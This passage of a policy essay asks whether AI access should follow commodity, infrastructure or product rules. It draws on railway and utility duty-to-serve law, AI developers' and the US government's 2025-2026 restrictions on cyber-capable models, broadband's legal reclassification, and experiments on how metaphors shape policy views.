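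Union Pacific argued that the risk was unnecessary because all four destinations had much closer sources of chlorine (*STB Seeking Public Comment on UP Request for Declaratory Order*). This was sensible, since people living along the line would have borne a danger that neither the seller nor the buyer paid for. But the Transportation Department and the Transportation Security Administration sided with the shippers, and only one other railway, CSX, supported Union Pacific (Watson, *Shippers Oppose Petition By Union Pacific Seeking STB Permission to Decline Hazmat*). The Board ruled that Union Pacific had to provide both rates and service (Bulk Transporter, *NACD hails ruling affirming railroad's hazmat obligation*, 2009). Federal agencies had already set safety rules for carrying chlorine, and a railway that could follow them couldn't refuse a shipment just because the buyers could have bought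 chlorine closer to home.

A railway can also turn customers away with its prices or its terms. The Surface Transportation Board (2010) found that Union Pacific was charging US Magnesium too much to carry chlorine to two towns in Arizona, and ordered new rates. Union Pacific had also published terms that made shippers of toxic gases cover its losses from an accident unless the railway was at fault. In 2013 the Board declined to declare those terms reasonable, because they were too broad and the railway hadn't justified them.

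### Lawful refusals

Carriers never had to accept everything. In *Deplatforming* (2023), Sitaraman traces how American carriers, utilities and banks have excluded customers since the nineteenth century. Around 1900 a railway could refuse explosives, and carriers sometimes had a duty to refuse. In 1939 a Massachusetts court ruled that a jury could find a Boston streetcar operator negligent for not keeping off a drunk man who pushed a woman and broke her leg.

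Utilities had similar powers. In the 1850s a Milwaukee shopkeeper wanted gas lighting but rejected the terms of the town's only gas company. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 1858 that the company could make rules for the "convenience and security of the public", then examined whether its terms were reasonable. Utilities today can generally refuse to connect a building with dangerous wiring until someone repairs it. When the US Supreme Court told Otter Tail to carry power for rival town systems, it accepted that the company could refuse if doing so would threaten its ability to serve the public.

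The legal form that emerges is a duty to serve with reasonable, published exceptions. The refusals that courts and regulators upheld usually met these conditions:

- The reason was non-payment, lack of capacity, damage to the service, or harm to other customers or the public. Dislike of a customer, political disagreement and commercial rivalry didn't count.
- The company had announced its rules in advance.
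- It gave the customer a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was serious or immediate.
- The customer could challenge the refusal before a court or a commission.

Outside review matters because a company can present a commercial motive as a safety concern. In 1922 a pipeline company said it refused to carry small batches of oil because they would contaminate other customers' oil. The Interstate Commerce Commission noted that the same interests controlled the pipeline and its biggest customer, and rejected the explanation.

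Sitaraman also describes failures of this tradition. By the end of the nineteenth century, southern states were requiring railways to segregate passengers by race. People excluded on national security grounds still have weak protections. Those on the federal no-fly list get no advance notice and may never learn why they were listed, although they can submit evidence.

### How AI developers restricted access

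AI developers have no general duty to serve every customer, but in 2025 and 2026 they and the US government began to exclude customers in a more organised way.

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned by firms based in places it doesn't serve, such as China, from using its services, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives a security reason, that the Chinese government could compel these companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and a competitive one, that the companies might use Claude's answers to train rival models. A railway commission would have accepted the first reason but probably not the second. Anthropic put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), so the ban was not simply an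 attempt to make money.

The restrictions in 2026 mostly concerned hacking. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software helps both the bank's defenders and anyone who wants to rob it. In April, Anthropic gave nearly 50 partners, including Apple and Microsoft, a preview of its Mythos model through Project Glasswing. It later invited about 150 more organisations, such as power, water and telecoms companies, but they had to meet its security requirements first (Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*).

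OpenAI had announced a similar programme in February. By May it had three levels, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and may direct the user to the programme. For verified defenders, it will write an exploit that they can test in their own environment. A version called GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run an exploit against a live system that the customer has permission to test.

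These programmes mostly vary how much a model refuses, not how capable it is. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber wasn't meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's restricted Mythos 5.2 and public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Biologists can apply for Mythos through a separate verification programme. Scarcity therefore can't be the main reason for refusing a customer.

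In June the US government began making these decisions itself. On the 12th the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone to ensure compliance. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter didn't detail the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By contrast, in February the Pentagon had complained that Anthropic restricted Claude too much.

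Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to hold back a model before its launch (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", starting with about 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). The criteria for approval were unclear. The administration dropped the limits in early July after a Commerce Department centre tested the model, but it hadn't finished writing standards for such releases (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

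| Restriction | Who decided | Criteria | Way to contest a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership ban, September 2025 | Anthropic | More than 50% ownership from an unsupported region | None described |
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Anthropic | Invitation, then security checks | None described |
| OpenAI's cyber programme, as of May 2026 | OpenAI | Verified identity, defensive work, secure accounts | None described |
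| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department | Nationality | None described |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 | US government | Unpublished | None described |
| Anthropic's cyber programme, October 2026 | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Published for each tier | Reapply to Anthropic after seven days |

The October version of Anthropic's programme is the closest to the older legal form. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists what each kind of applicant must prove and sets a target of two days for decisions on the lowest tier and two weeks for the middle one. Refused applicants cannot appeal to anyone outside the company, and Anthropic can withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. After the June order, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a "transparent, fair,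 clear" process set out in law. Its refused customers could reasonably ask for something similar, although they can try OpenAI, while an AI company cannot turn to another government.

The chlorine ruling would be difficult to apply to AI models. Union Pacific had to carry the gas partly because public agencies had already decided how to move it safely. In June 2026 no equivalent rules existed for releasing a model, so developers could not show that they had met a safety standard, and customers could not show that a refusal went beyond what one required.

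### Cohen's objection

In *Public Utility for What?* (2026), Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that utility law is good at guaranteeing access to an infrastructure but poor at dealing with its design and inputs. An electricity commission can give every household a connection at a fair price whether the power comes from coal or sunlight. Cohen adds that the old arrangements aimed at a steady supply of cheap inputs, and that the companies they protected have been among the loudest opponents of cleaner inputs.

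In AI, Cohen's main concern is training data. Large platforms supply website and app developers with ready-made software that also collects data on users' behaviour. The platforms are designed to gather this data and to encourage certain kinds of content, and AI developers train models on the resulting data and content. Cohen thinks this contributes to models that present fiction as fact and produce antisocial material. Equal access would give everyone the same flawed model on the same terms. She also warns that opening large data centres to more model developers could deepen the industry's dependence on very large clusters of chips.

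Her objection also applies to the cyber and biology programmes. Vetting controls who may use a dangerous ability but does not settle whether a developer should have built it into the model. A developer might instead leave some research on dangerous viruses out of the training data, and would then have less to withhold.

The best reply to Cohen is that utility law never had to address these problems alone. She points out that the Clean Air Act limits power stations' pollution and that separate rules protect critical infrastructure from failure. She also calls proposals for wider access to data centres and computing power "surely good ideas". Many states require utilities to buy some renewable power, so lawmakers can regulate inputs while keeping the duty to serve. On this view, her argument supports adding rules about training data but not dropping rules about access.

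This seems right, but it depends on somebody passing the other rules. American power stations have had federal pollution limits for decades. Even the EU's rules on training data summaries and copyright wouldn't change much about what Cohen describes.

### A security firm that can't get the model

Suppose five people in Rotterdam start a firm that tests clients' security by breaking into their systems with permission. After nine months the firm applies for the middle tier of Anthropic's programme so that Claude will help it write exploits. It has one certified tester and no accreditation. Anthropic refuses, because it asks small firms like this for a year of business registration, at least two certified testers, public information about their services and evidence of recent work.

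The firm may still get the lowest tier, which covers checking flaws in its own systems. It can reapply in a week, but it won't be a year old for another three months. It could get around the age rule by getting public credit for finding a new flaw in someone's software. Even with the middle tier, it would need separate approval to use Claude on clients' systems.

**Under commodity rules**, the firm has no grounds for complaint, because a seller can usually choose its buyers and a buyer it turns away can go to another seller. Export controls depend on where a customer comes from and who owns it, not on its competence or honesty, so they would have cut off the Dutch firm in June along with everyone else, and would probably let it through now. A futures contract on tokens wouldn't get it the model. Its best hope is OpenAI, provided that OpenAI accepts it and OpenAI's model is a good substitute.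 Whether the model is a good substitute is hard to judge, because the cybersecurity scores that Anthropic publishes for its own and OpenAI's models come from different sets of tasks.

Under infrastructure regulation, the firm could complain to a commission, which would start from a duty to serve. The refusal followed a published rule, and preventing harm to the public is an accepted reason for refusing service. The commission would then ask whether the rule was reasonable. Suppose 1,000 firms apply and 10 of them are fronts for criminals. If the rule stops 9 of the 10 but also turns away 198 of the 990 honest firms, it excludes 22 honest firms for every criminal one. It is worthwhile only if admitting a criminal firm does more than 22 times as much harm as refusing an honest one.

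That is plausible for a model this good at hacking. But Anthropic normally keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse and can cut off a customer it catches, which reduces the harm from a mistake. Anthropic would have to produce evidence for its rule, which the railway failed to do for its liability terms.

The commission would also look at competition, because Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic doesn't yet approve outside products in which customers can prompt the less restricted models directly. It has a good safety reason, since a vetted firm could otherwise pass its access on to people nobody has checked. But the commission would want to know whether Claude Security's customers face the same limits. It would probably uphold Anthropic's refusal for now, but require the company to give specific reasons and accept an outside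 review.

**Under product rules**, the firm has no claim either, because the public model works as Anthropic intended and hasn't injured anyone. Product law also gives Anthropic a reason to be strict. If Anthropic admits a criminal front that then attacks a hospital, the hospital might sue. If it refuses the Rotterdam firm, and one of the firm's clients is attacked through a flaw Claude would have found, the client has no realistic claim. Anthropic loses the firm's fees, but these are probably small compared with the client's losses. A developer that answered only to product law would therefore tend to turn away too many honest customers.

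## Whether changing the label changes the rules

A utility commission would hear the Rotterdam firm, but a court applying product law would not, so the government's choice of rules matters. But officials may choose the rules first and the label afterwards. American broadband is the closest thing to a test of this, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has repeatedly changed broadband's legal label since 2002 while the networks stayed the same.

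### Two labels for broadband

The Communications Act treats a "telecommunications service" as a common carrier under Title II and regulates an "information service" only lightly under Title I, as Gibson Dunn's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC’s “Net Neutrality” Order* (2025) explains. A telecommunications service carries what the customer sends without changing it, while an information service lets the customer store, process or retrieve information. A broadband provider arguably does both, because it carries data and looks up web addresses.

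In 2002 the FCC decided that cable broadband was an information service, so cable companies didn't have to sell capacity on their lines to independent internet providers. Brand X, a small provider in California, sued. It lost in the Supreme Court in 2005, by six votes to three, because judges then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a rule called Chevron deference. Justice Clarence Thomas compared broadband to a car, because nobody says that a dealer offers an engine and a chassis. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, compared it to a pizzeria that delivers, which offers delivery as well as pizza.

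The FCC then tried to impose some common-carrier duties without the label. According to Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down*, it published voluntary guidelines in 2005 and tried to enforce them in 2008 against Comcast, which had been slowing file-sharing traffic. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that the agency lacked the power to do so. The FCC wrote formal rules, but in 2014 the same court struck down the bans on blocking and discrimination because they treated providers as common carriers when the FCC had classified them as something else.

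Thirteen months later the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service. Its net neutrality rules banned providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites, or charging them for priority. But the FCC declined to apply 27 provisions of Title II and more than 700 related regulations, including those on approving prices in advance and unbundling lines.

| Decision | Label | What appeared | What vanished |
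|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Information service | Nothing | Any duty on cable companies to sell line access to independent providers |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | Bans on blocking, slowing and paid priority, and a duty to charge reasonable prices | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversight, because the FTC can't regulate common carriers |
| 2017 | Information service | FTC oversight again | The 2015 bans and pricing duty, though providers still had to disclose how they managed traffic |
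| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Bans much like those of 2015, on paper | FTC oversight, on paper |
| January 2025 (court) | Information service | Nothing | The 2024 rules |

The FCC's 2024 net neutrality rules never took effect because the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit suspended them that August (Brown, Augustino and Mercer, *Applying Loper Bright, Sixth Circuit Sets Aside FCC's Net Neutrality Rules*, 2025). The Supreme Court had ended Chevron deference earlier that summer, so the judges had to find the best reading of the law themselves (Davis Polk, *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations*). They held that both fixed and mobile broadband are information services (Congressional Research Service, *No More Deference*, 2025). A future FCC therefore can't easily bring back the utility label unless Congress changes the law or the Supreme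 Court disagrees with the ruling.

The FCC's commissioners split by party in 2015, 2017 and 2024, with Democrats for the utility label and Republicans against it. They seem to have decided on the rules before the label, especially since the FCC adopted the label only after it lost its preferred rules in court in 2014. But the agency couldn't have kept those rules without the power the label gave it, and it decided how much of that power to use.

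Removing the label also moved the dispute to the states. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and in 2022 an appeals court let it stand, reasoning that an agency that had given up its power to regulate couldn't stop a state from regulating.

### The effect on investment

Opponents of the utility label predicted that providers would build less. George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a research group, compared telecoms investment with that of industries that had followed a similar path until 2010, when the FCC first proposed the label. He estimated that the proposal reduced investment from 2011 to 2015 by 20 to 30%, or $30 billion to $40 billion a year. Nearly all of that period came before the label changed, so he was mainly measuring the effect of the threat of a change. His estimate also depends on which industries he used for comparison.

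The economist Hal Singer and Free Press, a group that campaigned for the 2015 rules, added up what providers reported spending. Singer found that 12 large providers spent 5.6% less in 2016 than in 2014. Free Press found that listed providers spent 5% more in the two years after the 2015 vote than in the two years before. They used different baselines and adjusted the accounts differently, and neither had a comparison group. Mobile companies were also finishing their 4G networks around then, which would have cut spending under either label.

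Christopher Hooton, then at a trade association for Google, Facebook and other internet companies, found no effect on investment from the 2010 and 2015 net neutrality rules or the later repeal. Wolfgang Briglauer and colleagues compared 32 countries from 2003 to 2019 and estimated that such rules reduced fibre investment by 22 to 25%. This is the broadest comparison, but it measures the effect of the rules rather than the label, since the European Union bans similar practices without classifying broadband as a utility.

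A company that lays fibre expects to use it for decades, so it had little reason to change its plans for a label that the next administration would probably remove. Even if the American label's effect on investment was close to zero, a lasting utility label might still affect investment in data centres.

### Experiments on metaphor

A label could also lead to regulation by changing what voters and legislators want. The best-known evidence comes from crime policy. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a report on rising crime in a fictional city and asked what the city should do. The crime figures were identical, but half the students read that crime was a beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Among those who made a usable suggestion, 74% of the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences,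 against 56% of the virus group. The effect size (Cohen's w) was about 0.18, where 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor was what had influenced them.

In a second experiment, with 253 people, changing a single word produced a similar gap, 71% against 54%. In another, a metaphor placed in the last sentence had no effect on what people wanted to investigate.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". They ran four experiments, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people, and found no difference between the three versions. In the two experiments that also asked for people's views beforehand, reading about crime made them keener on enforcement whichever word the report used.

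Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had changed their minds about one of the five answers, neighbourhood watch programmes. Their 2011 participants rated these as closer to enforcement, and those in 2014 as closer to social reform. They pooled the largest of the four experiments with a new one and counted neighbourhood watch as social reform. The beast group then favoured enforcement slightly more, by 34.0% to 29.6%. The effect reversed under the old scoring, which makes the finding fragile.

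Their cleaner test gave 521 people a choice between police patrols and education. In the beast group 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group, an effect size (w) of 0.09. Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points, about three times as much as the two metaphor groups, although the 2011 paper had said that a metaphor could matter more than party.

*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016), which tested 115 people, gave equally shaky support. It found the effect after excluding the 26% of answers that mixed both approaches, but the effect wasn't statistically significant under the original study's scoring method.

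There is better evidence that framing in general has an effect than that these two words do. Amsalem and Zoizner, in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small when people encountered competing frames, as people who follow AI policy do.

### Experiments on descriptions of AI

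The closest experiment on AI, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), tested human-like language. It analysed responses from 815 Americans who read several pages about language models, recommendation systems or the dangers of AI. The texts on the first two topics described either how models "think and make the decisions they do" or the models' mechanisms. On 12 of 13 measures, including blame for harm and fear of losing control, the evidence favoured no difference between the two styles, and on the other it was inconclusive. The 97 people who instead read about the dangers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The content seems to have mattered more than the wording, at least in a single sitting.

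Research on support for regulation mostly varies things other than the label given to AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested different designs of AI rules in seven countries. It found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, while political ideology made no clear difference. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), reviewing earlier work, notes that support depends partly on how the regulation itself is framed.

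There seems to be no published experiment in which different groups are told that AI is a commodity, infrastructure or a product and then asked which rules they want. If the effect were as small as 0.09, researchers would need about 1,000 people to compare just two of the labels reliably.

### Maas's survey of AI metaphors

Matthijs Maas, who surveyed 55 analogies for AI for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that metaphors can affect policy at five points: what engineers build, what researchers study, which problems reach the regulatory agenda, which remedies legislators consider and how courts apply the law. He groups the analogies by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has.

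Each analogy draws attention to different policies. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons, as a strategic asset, think of races between states and proliferation. People who see a model as a base for other products worry that its flaws will pass into those products, and about the developer's liability. In copyright suits, lawyers for artists have called image generators collage tools that store compressed copies of the artists' work. Others have answered that a generator is more like an art inspector who measures every picture, a comparison that would make training easier to defend.

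Some of Maas's historical examples don't show that the metaphor mattered most. The American military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of war like land or sea, and this supported the creation of US Cyber Command. But the military had obvious reasons to want such a command regardless of the metaphor. His evidence is stronger on definitions that legislators or agencies write into rules. American export controls in the 1990s set fixed thresholds for "high-performance computers", but computers were improving too fast for any fixed definition to last.

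Metaphors may matter most by changing what people are willing to discuss. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology helps legitimise debate about ambitious proposals, even though some nuclear policies wouldn't work for AI. Maas, who doesn't look for a correct metaphor, suggests that policymakers ask what else they could compare AI to and what each comparison hides.

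### Who promotes each label

In August 2026 CME Group said its planned futures would "turn compute into a standardized, tradable commodity", and one of its executives compared compute with oil. CME would earn a fee on each contract, and the commodity label makes a new and unproven market sound established. This doesn't make the contracts a bad idea, but the futures regulator doubted that compute is standardised.

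In May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that AI was now infrastructure, like electricity and the internet. Sam Altman wrote a month later that the cost of intelligence should eventually fall close to the cost of electricity. Comparing AI to a utility makes it easier for companies to ask for grid connections, land and public money, because a utility is something everybody needs. That October, OpenAI asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. Neither Altman nor Huang was asking for a commission to set his prices, as the electricity executive Samuel Insull had.

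**Strategic asset.** Officials who describe AI this way gain discretion, because courts are usually reluctant to second-guess national security decisions, but the description doesn't determine how they use that discretion. In 2025 the Trump administration first restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then allowed them, while describing AI as a race with China throughout. The rules changed while the label stayed the same, unlike with broadband, where both changed together.

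Injured people and their lawyers gain most from the product label, because it can spare them from proving carelessness. Companies often resist labels that carry duties. Maas gives the example of social media firms that insisted they were technology companies, not media companies.

### Labels as legal switches

Many lawyers would say that a label matters mainly because it determines which agency and statute apply, and that speeches and metaphors are a distraction. Broadband fits this view. Classifying it as a "telecommunications service" moved oversight of providers from the FTC to the FCC, with effects beyond net neutrality. EPIC's *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025) explains that the privacy group had supported the 2024 rules because they would probably have stopped providers from selling customers' location data without consent. That protection depended on the same classification.

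This view also explains why some labels have more effect than others. Calling a chatbot a product can decide a lawsuit, but calling compute a commodity changes little in American law. Calling a cloud company infrastructure gives American regulators no power over its prices or customers, because Congress hasn't passed a law for cloud companies like the one it passed for telecommunications services.

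The legal view does less to explain where the statutes come from. Somebody has to persuade legislators that an industry resembles a railway before they write a common-carrier law for it, as Oklahoma's lawmakers did when they declared ice a public business. Since *Nebbia*, the Constitution has seldom stopped American legislators from passing such laws. After the Sixth Circuit's ruling, an agency that wants to apply an existing statute to AI will have to convince judges that its label fits the best reading of the law, so supporters of access rules for AI will probably need new statutes from Congress or the states.
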